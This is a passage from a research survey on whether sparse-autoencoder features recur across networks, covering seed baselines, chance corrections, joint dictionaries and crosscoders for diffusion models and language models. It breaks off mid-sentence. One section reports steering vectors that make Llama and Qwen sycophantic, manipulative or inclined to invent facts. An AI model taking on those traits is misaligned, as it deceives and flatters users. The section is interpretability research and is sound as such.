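In a study of November 2026, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a network. The networks were two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from a layer and recorded how the encoder's output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if

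Σ ‖δ_match − δ_feature‖² / Σ ‖δ_feature‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ is the change in the output and the sums run over images. The match therefore had to reproduce the original effect with an error of at most half its size. Each setting had 2,560 pairs:

| Encoder and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

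No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, or when the second dictionary had random directions. The large differences between the settings may come partly from the dictionaries. The dictionary for DINOv2's layer 6 had 552 features active per token, compared with 76 for the smaller one at layer 11. More active features also reduced the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

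A high cosine was not enough. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. A formula from Li's paper helps to explain why. At the layer where the features act, the relative error is

1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

where c is the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is smallest when r = c·ρ, where it equals 1 − (c·ρ)². To bring it down to 0.25, c·ρ must be at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Checking the error at this layer predicted whether a pair would pass the output test for all but about 1% of pairs, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is too low for anyone who wants matched features to be interchangeable.

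Researchers could adapt this test to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT, because both predict noise for the same latent. They would remove the U-Net's Samoyed feature, record the change in the predicted noise, and compare it with the change from removing the matching DiT feature. The cosine c is undefined across networks, so the activations alone cannot replace the test.

### Agreement by chance

Unrelated networks can also get high similarity scores. Most recent work on this problem concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. It concerns whole representations, while the universality hypothesis concerns individual features.

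In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured chance agreement by shuffling the images of one network, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They recomputed the score for many shuffles and took a high percentile of the results as a threshold τ. They then rescaled each score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s was below τ.

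The correction matters most for CKA, whose chance level rises with the width of the layers. If activations varied equally in all directions, the expected CKA between two unrelated layers of widths 1,280 and 1,152 would be about 0.54 on 1,024 images and about 0.02 on 50,000. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers these values. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level on n images is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

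Searching for the best pair of layers inflates scores further, as it does with probes. Mahajan and colleagues took nine activation maps from each of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, so a search over them would involve 81 comparisons, though fewer would be independent because the maps from Stable Diffusion 3, the transformer, are so similar. To correct for this inflation, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole search after every shuffle and compared the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

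Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The other scores that depend on overall geometry also lost their trends, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, rather than on the overall geometry.

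In an October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned the correction itself. They found that the threshold for a search over layers depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a large model has 0.60 and 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model now scores lower than the smaller one. Similarly, the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 models, though it barely changed the trend for another family, Pythia.

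The corrected trend kept its sign in all four families of language models when the layers were chosen in advance. However, the LLaMA-1 family had only three sizes, and its trend unexpectedly reversed when each pair of layers was corrected before the search. Whether the overall geometry converges therefore remains an open question. For a U-Net and a transformer, it is again safest to choose the layers on separate photographs.

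A weakness of neighbour scores is that they can depend heavily on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared an image encoder with a language model and found that the share of common neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 images to choose from, but only 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a Samoyed might be any other dog, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image encoder's nearest neighbour may be a dog in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same breed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to keeping the number of neighbours fixed, which makes the test finer-grained as the collection grows.

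Scores should decline less for two image networks than for a vision model paired with a language model. Koepke and colleagues found stable scores for pairs of models that process the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues found that scores declined for pairs of vision models, but much more slowly than for vision-language pairs. Testing whether two denoisers share features for individual dog breeds still requires many photographs of each breed, since a small collection can only show that both group dogs together.

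*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond neighbours. For each model, the team linked all images into a tree with the smallest possible total length. The trees of more capable models increasingly linked the same images, but the lengths of the links matched much less. Shi and colleagues object that about 88% of the links two models share join an image to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to a comparison of nearest neighbours.

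*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. This is a more basic objection, and it applies to every method based on correlation, including feature matching. If every Samoyed in a collection stands in snow, a feature for Samoyeds and a feature for snow scenes with dogs will be perfectly correlated. Researchers can separate them only by using other photographs, such as ones of Samoyeds indoors, or by intervening on the features.

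Rare features are the main source of chance agreement between two dictionaries. Suppose a U-Net feature is active in one of 1,000 photographs, and a transformer's dictionary has 18,432 features that are each active in one photograph at random. About 18 of them will be active in the same photograph as the U-Net feature, and any active at the same position would correlate perfectly with it. Researchers should therefore measure a baseline by shuffling one model's photographs and repeating the entire matching procedure. They should keep the positions inside each photograph in place, so that features that respond to the corners or edges of the frame still match after shuffling. The baseline can then also be used to remove agreement that has nothing to do with what the pictures show.

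### From a match rate to a comparison of architectures

Suppose that 30% of a U-Net's features match a transformer's, that 40% match between two dictionaries trained on the same network, and that 2% match after shuffling. These numbers are invented. The match above chance, as a share of what the seed baseline allows, is

(30 − 2) / (40 − 2) = 28/38 ≈ 74%

In this case, a match rate of 30% between the two networks would be about three-quarters of the highest rate the method can be expected to show, so it would be stronger agreement than it sounds.

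The calculation is fair only if all three rates come from the same procedure. Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42% cannot serve as the seed baseline, because they come from language models and from cosines between directions. Researchers would need to train two dictionaries on each denoiser and match them by activations, using the same photographs, dictionary size and threshold as in the comparison between architectures. The two denoisers may also have different seed baselines. If the U-Net's were 40% and the transformer's 50%, the result would be 74% with the U-Net's baseline and 58% with the transformer's, and it would be better to report both.

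Even a good ratio does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the seed baseline retrains only the dictionary and keeps the network fixed. If two U-Nets trained separately on the same images matched at 31%, a rate of 30% between a U-Net and a transformer would mean that architecture made almost no difference. The 26-point gap from the seed baseline would then come mostly from training a second network, whatever its architecture.

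### When features split or merge

A match rate also depends on how finely each dictionary divides the same concept. Suppose a U-Net has one feature for thick-coated dogs, which is active in 4% of photographs. A transformer has four features that divide these dogs by breed, each active in 1%. If the features are simply on or off, the correlation between the general feature and each breed feature is

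√(0.01 · 0.96 / (0.04 · 0.99)) ≈ 0.49

At a threshold of 0.7, no features match, even though the transformer's four breed features together reproduce the U-Net's general feature exactly. At a threshold of 0.4, all five features match under the nearest-partner rule, but one-to-one matching pairs only one of the four breed features with the general one. The transformer's match rate is therefore 0%, 25% or 100%, depending on the threshold and the matching rule.

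Giving both dictionaries the same number of features reduces this risk but may not remove it, since one could still use many features to distinguish kinds of dogs and the other to distinguish textures.

Researchers can test for splitting by predicting each feature from several features of the other dictionary. Li did this with dictionaries of equal width on the same encoder, and it helped little. In the setting where 1,790 pairs had passed, using a weighted combination of all the features in the second dictionary raised the number to 1,852. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures between seeds, though it may matter more between architectures. Predicting a feature from a combination is also weaker evidence than a match. If four breed features together predict the general dog feature, the transformer holds the same information, but removing one of those features would remove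 only one breed. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on both networks, which makes matching unnecessary.

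## Training one dictionary on several models

A joint dictionary gives two or more networks a common list of features. If feature 300 responds to Samoyeds in a U-Net, researchers can check directly whether it also responds to them in a transformer. But training that rewards agreement between networks can create that agreement, so a joint dictionary needs as much checking as a set of matched feature pairs.

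### Neurons that recur across networks

The first searches for shared units used single neurons. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared three GANs with five networks that recognise or encode images, three of them convolutional and two transformers. The GANs generated 1,600 images for each search, and the other networks processed them. For every pair of neurons, the researchers resized the activation maps to the same grid and computed their correlation over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the five most correlated with the other. They then matched all five networks to the same GAN, which linked neurons across the whole set.

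About 50 shared concepts typically emerged, including noses, ears, contours and the colour red. The matches were good enough to transfer a pose. The team adjusted the random input of a GAN trained on cats until its matched neurons responded like those of another network processing an image of a dog. The GAN then generated a cat in the dog's pose.

None of these generators was a diffusion model. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, added some, pairing one-step diffusion transformers with image encoders of similar size. This time, each neuron had to be the other's single best match. The number of matched neurons, R, grew with the total number of neurons, N, as

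R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was. When the team shuffled the image positions in one network, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number no longer grew steadily with network size.

They explain the growth with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. A feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The network performs best when important features have neurons almost to themselves, and the number of such neurons grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.7. Less important features stay mixed together, differently in each network. As the model predicts, in larger image encoders matched neurons responded more often to a single coherent pattern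 and unmatched neurons less often, as judged by GPT-5.4.

A dog breed such as the Samoyed is a fairly rare pattern, so a small denoiser may have no neuron that responds specifically to it, even if a sparse dictionary could find a feature for it. Matching neurons would then understate what a U-Net and a transformer share. Two copies of the language model Pythia 410M, trained from different random seeds, had only 5,178 matched neurons out of 98,304, or about 5%, so a 5% rate between a U-Net and a transformer would not be evidence that architecture matters. The 2026 study did not measure the rate between a U-Net and a transformer, because all its diffusion models were transformers.

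### The universal sparse autoencoder

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models. These were DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the numbering of the features is common to all three. One training step works like this:

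1. Run all three models on the same photographs.
2. Choose one model at random, say SigLIP, and encode its activations a_i as z = TopK(W_i(a_i − b_i)).
3. Decode z with all three decoders, which gives a reconstruction D_j z of each model's activations.
4. Add up the three errors, Σ_j ‖a_j − D_j z‖, and adjust SigLIP's encoder and decoder to reduce the sum.

SigLIP's decoder affects only the reconstruction of SigLIP's own activations, so training aligns SigLIP with the other models through its encoder. The encoder is trained to produce features from which the DINOv2 and ViT decoders can also reconstruct those models' activations. The models can have different widths because each has its own encoder and decoder matrices.

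To measure how widely the models share a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it is active in each. If p_i is the fraction of those activations that come from model i, the firing entropy is

H = −(1/log 3) · Σ p_i · log p_i

H is 1 if a feature is active equally often in all three models, about 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features had values close to 1, and a second group had values around 0.6. Few were below 0.2.

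A feature can score 1 even if it responds to different photographs in each model, so the team also measured co-firing, the share of a feature's activations in one model that coincide with activations in both of the others. For roughly the 100 most important features, this share was between 50% and 80%. Overall, it was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

A feature's importance here is its contribution to the reconstruction, calculated as the squared length of its direction multiplied by its average activation. The correlation between importance and number of co-firings was 0.63 across all features and 0.89 among those that co-fired at least 1,000 times. The team concludes that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

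Part of this correlation probably comes from how common a feature is. For example, two features might both have directions of length 1 and strength 1 when active, and each might co-fire half the times it is active. If one is active on 10% of image patches and the other on 1%, their average activations are 0.1 and 0.01. The common feature is 100 times as important and co-fires ten times as often, although the models share both features to the same degree. Correlating importance with the proportion of co-firings, instead of the number, would avoid this problem.

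The features used mainly by one model suggest some real differences between the models. DINOv2's features tended to represent geometry, and SigLIP's represented text. The team also synthesised images that activated a shared feature as strongly as possible in each model. Simple patterns such as curves were much larger in the images for DINOv2 than in those for the other two models.

The small number of model-specific features is harder to interpret because the training favours features that help reconstruct all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model alone. Only 38% of the joint dictionary's features had a match with a cosine above 0.5 in the ViT's own dictionary, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Random vectors had no such matches. But two dictionaries trained separately on the same model can also differ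 a great deal, so joint training may not explain the whole gap.

All three models are transformers. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) included a convolutional network, ConvNeXt. Fixed random matrices converted every model's activations to the same width, so one encoder could process them all. A learned gate then divided the encoder's features between a shared dictionary and a private one for each model.

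For ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and a ViT, the shared dictionary alone explained about 58% of the variance on average, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 63%. By itself, ConvNeXt's private dictionary explained 6%, compared with 8% for the ViT's and about 20% for DINOv2's. The convolutional network therefore did not seem to depend on private features more than the transformers did.

However, the models could be reconstructed well without describing each photograph in the same way. In a test with four models and 5,000 photographs, Zhu and Luo used the shared part of one model's reconstruction to look for the same photograph in another model. The correct photograph came first only 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance, so the models clearly had something in common, but usually not enough to identify a photograph. The universal sparse autoencoder also translated poorly between models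 in their tests. It explained 61% of the variance when it encoded and decoded the same model, but only 20% when it decoded a different one.

### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reads all the networks at once. For two networks with activations x_A and x_B, the features are

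f = ReLU(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

Two decoders reconstruct x_A and x_B from f, and training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + Σ_i f_i · (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

where d_i^A and d_i^B are feature i's directions in the two networks. The last term encourages sparse features and short directions. If a feature is useless for reconstructing network B, this term shrinks d_i^B towards zero. The relative decoder norm uses this to classify features:

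r_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A relative norm near 0 means that the feature belongs to A, near 1 that it belongs to B, and near 0.5 that both networks share it. Lindsey and colleagues found three clear groups of this kind when they compared activations before and after one layer of a language model. They treated values from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, but they call that range arbitrary, and it may not suit two separately trained image generators. Researchers also have to normalise the activations first, because if B's were ten times as large as A's, a feature equally important in both would have a relative norm of about 0.91.

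### How joint training can create sharing

Imagine a U-Net with a feature for Samoyeds and a transformer with only a feature for white fur, which responds equally to Samoyeds and polar bears. A crosscoder can reconstruct both networks perfectly with two features:

- Feature 1 is active on Samoyeds. It adds the Samoyed direction in the U-Net and the white-fur direction in the transformer.
- Feature 2 is active on other white animals. It adds the white-fur direction in the transformer and nothing in the U-Net.

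The transformer cannot distinguish a Samoyed from a polar bear, so the crosscoder gets the breed from the U-Net's activations. Feature 1 still has a relative norm of 0.5 if the two directions have the same length, which makes it look like a Samoyed feature shared by both models.

A more accurate dictionary would have a Samoyed feature for the U-Net alone and a white-fur feature for the transformer alone. If the directions have length 1, Lindsey and colleagues' penalty is 2 per Samoyed photograph for both dictionaries. A crosscoder that uses TopK would favour the misleading dictionary, because that dictionary needs only one active feature per photograph instead of two.

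Researchers can detect this error by hiding one network's activations and checking whether the feature still responds. Without the U-Net's activations, feature 1 would no longer respond to Samoyeds. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports a similar problem across the layers of language models. The decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but a feature's activation depended on only about two layers on average. The paper's remedy includes hiding random layers during training. The universal sparse autoencoder avoids the Samoyed error more directly, because it encodes one model at a time.

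Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features that seem to belong to one network tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things. A "transformer-only" feature therefore needs checking, because it could be a mixture of things the other features didn't capture.

Using the same directions for every model also risks representing each model less accurately, because the same concept may have a different direction in each. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied models that place images and captions in the same space. For 65 kinds of object, they trained separate dictionaries on images and captions and found that the two directions for the same object had an average cosine of only about 0.49. Representing both with a single direction halfway between them would lose a fraction (1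 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length, where ρ is their cosine, or about 26% for ρ = 0.49.

Lee and colleagues proved, for a simplified case with one concept, that a dictionary with enough capacity keeps the concept's two directions separate, but that a strong enough reward for using the same feature makes it optimal to merge them. Joint training does not always improve on matching separate dictionaries after training. On real data, matched dictionaries ranked the correct caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a joint dictionary with the same total number of parameters, and had slightly lower reconstruction error. The result applies most directly to methods that use a single shared set of directions, unlike the universal sparse autoencoder and the crosscoder, which learn separate directions for each model.

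A joint dictionary should also pass tests on photographs outside its training set, preferably from another collection. Researchers can encode each network's activations separately and check whether the same feature responds to the same photographs at the same positions. They can also train a second joint dictionary with one network's photographs shuffled, to measure how much agreement the method produces by chance. Finally, they can remove a feature from each network and compare the effects on the images it generates.

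### One dictionary for four blocks of SDXL

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trains one dictionary of 10,240 features on four attention blocks of SDXL, across all 50 denoising steps. The dictionary describes the updates that the blocks add to the residual stream. All four blocks have a width of 1,280, so they can use the same directions. Before encoding, *SharedSAE* divides each update by the typical size of updates in its block and adjusts it with a small matrix specific to that block. It then adds a correction for the denoising step to the feature scores and keeps the 20 highest.

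On average, the joint dictionary left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for separate dictionaries of the same size. These figures do not show that sharing a dictionary improves reconstruction, because they come from different activations. Lei and Yao tested separate dictionaries of the kind that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo, and did so at a single denoising step, while the joint dictionary reconstructed activations from all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0. The saving in parameters is clearer, with 28.1 million instead of 104.9 million.

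Lei and Yao also included a term in the training loss that pulls the average features of each block towards those of the middle block, so some of the agreement between blocks comes from the training. The blocks still differed in when they were active. As denoising proceeded, the activity related to a concept moved from the down path towards the middle block and the up path. For example, some features for horses or trains were strong on the down path early in denoising and then faded, while others grew stronger on the up path.

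One feature, number 6223, responded to the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove one animal could affect the others. Lei and Yao also point out that the same direction can have different effects at different blocks and steps, because the rest of the network processes it differently. A shared direction therefore doesn't guarantee a shared causal effect, even within one U-Net.

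To suppress nudity, they compared prompts with and without the concept, chose the ten most relevant features in each block and subtracted them during generation. They tested this on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the pictures in which an automatic detector found exposed body parts:

| Prompts | Pictures with a detection before | After |
|---|---|---|
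| 142 prompts used in earlier work | 59 | 1 |
| Prompts from all of I2P whose original picture had a detection | 139 | 1 |

The paper's abstract gives only the drop from 139 to 1. Lei and Yao selected the prompts in that set so that every original picture had a detection. On the 142 prompts, the best of the other methods left 16 pictures with a detection.

The detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits, which made up 65 of the 96 detections in the original pictures for the 142 prompts. The only detection left after suppression was a foot. The counts therefore measure the removal of bare skin in general, not just nudity, and they do not measure how much else changed in the pictures. Artistic styles were harder to suppress. Using 50 features per block weakened all five styles tested but did not fully remove any.

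SharedSAE covers one U-Net, whose blocks learned to work together during training, so features they share may not appear in a separately trained transformer.

### An experiment with a U-Net and a transformer

None of the joint dictionaries described here covers both a diffusion U-Net and a diffusion transformer, but researchers could combine parts of these methods to train one that does. Ideally, they would first train two U-Nets and two transformers from different random seeds. All four models would match in size, captioned images, VAE, text encoder, noise schedule and training target, and would receive the text through cross-attention. A pilot using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT would take less compute but be less controlled.

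Researchers would then run the networks on the same captioned latents at several noise levels, collect updates from several blocks and align the grids as in feature matching. They would also need to rescale each channel, since the channels with very large values that Gan and colleagues found in transformers could otherwise dominate the reconstruction error.

The universal sparse autoencoder is a good starting point for the dictionary because its separate encoders and decoders let networks of different widths share one set of features. Researchers could add private features for each network, as Zhu and Luo did, to represent patterns found in only one network. The main run should not include a loss term that rewards agreement between the networks.

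They would train such a dictionary on four kinds of pair, with several seeds for each dictionary:

| Networks | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Two U-Nets | Sharing between separately trained U-Nets |
| Two transformers | Sharing between separately trained transformers |
| A U-Net and a transformer | Sharing across architectures |
| A U-Net and a transformer, with one network's photographs shuffled | Sharing created by the method |

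The first two rows extend the seed baseline from dictionaries to whole networks, and the last is the chance baseline.

A feature should count as shared only if each network's own encoder activates it on the same new photographs. It should then pass Li's removal test, applied to the predicted noise. Researchers should also remove the feature throughout generation and compare the finished pictures, since small differences can add up over many steps.

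Training the dictionaries would take fairly little compute. Thasarathan and colleagues trained theirs in about three days on one graphics processor, and Zhu and Luo needed about 33 hours of processor time. Training the four denoisers would take most of the compute.

If a feature passed the activation test but failed the removal test, a monitor based on the joint dictionary might still work on both networks, but suppressing the concept would require a different intervention in each.

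## What comparisons of language models lead one to expect

Researchers have already run much of the experiment just described on language models, using two architectures, several random seeds and a chance baseline. Their results give some idea of what to expect from a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, though language models differ from image generators in ways that limit the comparison.

### Where the universality hypothesis came from

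The hypothesis began with image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In four convolutional networks that classify photographs, they had found neurons that respond to curves and others that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine detail, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Both kinds of neuron detect simple patterns, so they provide little evidence about whether networks learn the same complex concepts, such as dog breeds.

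Olah and colleagues warned that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be different features. For good evidence of the universality hypothesis, they wanted researchers to show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them. If the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to study each important model separately.

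The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks learn the same features and connect them in the same circuits. The weak form is only that features relate to each other in similar ways within each network, so that a transformation can map one network's feature space onto the other's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the terms differently, with "weak" referring to shared algorithms and "strong" to shared representations.

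*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found similar representations across random seeds, widths, architectures and data sets, and even between vision and language. Much of that evidence comes from whole-layer scores such as CKA, which do not identify individual features.

### Similar feature spaces in related transformers

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the weak form. They ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one model's dictionary with the feature in the other's whose activations correlated most with its own. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose features had no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same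 partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

For these pairs they compared the feature directions with two scores, SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA computes the distance between every two features in each model,

D_ij = ‖d_i − d_j‖

and correlates the ranks of these distances between the models. RSA is high if features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

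Middle layers scored highest, and the first layer showed no significant similarity. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings. The main directions therefore line up well after a linear transformation, but the distances between individual features agree only weakly. Both scores cover only a selected fifth of the pairs, chosen partly because both features respond to the same words.

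Groups of related features gave mixed results. In one comparison of two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. Features for countries matched well between the Pythia models, but the result for two Gemma models was not statistically significant. Lan and colleagues concluded that language models learn "weakly universal" features, and that a notable fraction of features are specific to one dictionary. Each pair of models used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). All the models were transformers, so the study does not measure the effect of architecture.

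### A transformer and a state-space model

The closest language equivalent of comparing a U-Net with a DiT comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model. Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer first mixes neighbouring tokens with a short convolution, then updates a running state:

h_i = F_a(c_i) · h_{i−1} + F_b(c_i)

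Here c_i is the output of the convolution at token i, F_a controls how much of the old state remains, and F_b controls what the layer adds. Information about earlier tokens has to pass through this state, while a transformer can attend to those tokens directly.

Both models learned from the same collection of text, used the same tokenizer and had a width of 768. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features after every block. They then ran both models on a million tokens and found, for each Pythia feature, the highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer. They also repeated the search with a second Pythia model and with second dictionaries for the original Pythia:

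| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries | Below 0.2 |

The first row is the seed baseline, the highest similarity the method can be expected to show. If chance is 0.2, Mamba reaches (0.681 − 0.2)/(0.806 − 0.2), or about 79%, of the baseline's similarity above chance. Mamba falls 0.125 short of the baseline. The comparison between two Pythia models already falls 0.081 short, so changing the architecture adds only 0.044. This may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gives each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches.

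Individual features varied widely around this average. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones responding to single tokens, such as punctuation marks, digits or word prefixes. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations. Two complex features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most. Wang, Ge and colleagues could not distinguish such pairs from features that really differed, so they did not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

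They also compared the circuits that transformers and Mamba use to continue a repeated pattern. When a text contains "A B" and A appears again, a language model often predicts B. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a second head, called an induction head, uses it to find what followed A before. To find the equivalent in Mamba, the team replaced activations along chosen paths with those from an altered text and measured how the prediction changed. The state in layer 17 affected the prediction most. That layer's convolution combined A and B, and the layer wrote the result into its state one token after B.

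The two models therefore use much the same algorithm but implement it with different components. A method that edits attention heads would not work on Mamba, which has no attention heads, even though Mamba performs the same task. The circuit comparison was qualitative and covered mainly this one behaviour, so it only weakly supports the strong form of the hypothesis.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a less favourable result, with only 5% of features transferring between architectures, and concludes that similar-looking features often encode different information. Transfer may be a stricter standard than correlation. Similarly, in Li's removal test on image encoders, many features that matched closely between seeds still had different effects.

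### Carrying steering vectors from Llama to Qwen

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both models are transformers, but they come from different developers and split text into different tokens. If one model had "1989" as a single token and the other had "198" and "9", the researchers paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". This aligned more than 99% of the texts they checked.

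Their crosscoder had 131,072 features and reserved 5% of them for each model alone. To test whether the remaining features really aligned the two models, they took three steering vectors from Llama that make its replies evil, sycophantic or full of invented facts. They had found these vectors without the crosscoder. To translate a vector v_A, they chose the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine with it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

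v_B = Σ w_i · d_i^B / Σ w_i, with w_i = cos(d_i^A, v_A)

They then rescaled v_B to the length of v_A. No single feature closely matched any of the three vectors; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. The features nearest the evil vector included ones for descriptions of torture, manipulation and fraud.

The translated vectors had recognisable effects: one made Qwen flattering, and another made it invent Nobel Prize winners, as Llama did. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, so the general trait carried over better than the exact way it was expressed. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed these effects only in sample replies. They did not report a success rate or compare the results with those from ten randomly chosen shared features, so the test shows that translation can work but not how reliably.

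The features reserved for one model include one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese government's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. According to the paper, such a feature has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, but the other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may represent the Chinese government's positions in some other way.

### Do crosscoders overstate what models share?

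Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, concluded that a standard crosscoder can overestimate shared structure. They compared an ordinary ("dense") transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Both had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and stories. The crosscoder classified many features as shared even though each feature's directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero.

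Near-zero cosines are weak evidence for that conclusion, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. Suppose the second model's activations were an exact rotation of the first's, x_B = R·x_A. The models would share every feature, but a feature with direction d in the first would have direction R·d in the second. For a random rotation in n dimensions, the cosine between d and R·d averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.04 for n = 768. Perfect sharing would therefore produce the near-zero cosines that the team took as a warning. A low cosine is more informative when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because the two start with the same coordinates.

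To address this problem, the team designated some features as shared and forced each to have the same direction in both models. In the rotation example, this would exclude nearly all the features that really are shared. With this method, the crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 for the dense model alone and 910 for the mixture of experts alone. The first figure depends partly on how many features the researchers designated as shared, so it doesn't measure how much the two architectures have in common. Chaudhari and colleagues also found some shared features whose two directions had a cosine near −1. Unrelated coordinates would almost never produce that by chance, so these features need another explanation.

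Other evidence does support their concern about false sharing. Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from known concepts and randomly transformed the second model's coordinates. Crosscoders consistently learned the shared concepts before those found in only one model.

Crosscoders can also mark a feature as specific to one model when both models have it. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the features that a standard crosscoder marked as most specific to Llama or Qwen and translated them into the other model with a separately trained linear map. Many had nearly the same steering effect there. So neither decoder norms nor cosines are enough to establish whether two models share a feature.

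### One dictionary for four language models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE: One Feature Dictionary Across Language Models*, trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with roughly one to two billion parameters. As in the universal sparse autoencoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder, and it can use the dictionary without the others. Despite the name, this September 2026 method differs from the one Lei and Yao applied to SDXL.

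For each piece of text, model m's encoder gives a list of feature scores, a_m. Half the time in training, the method selects 128 features by a joint vote:

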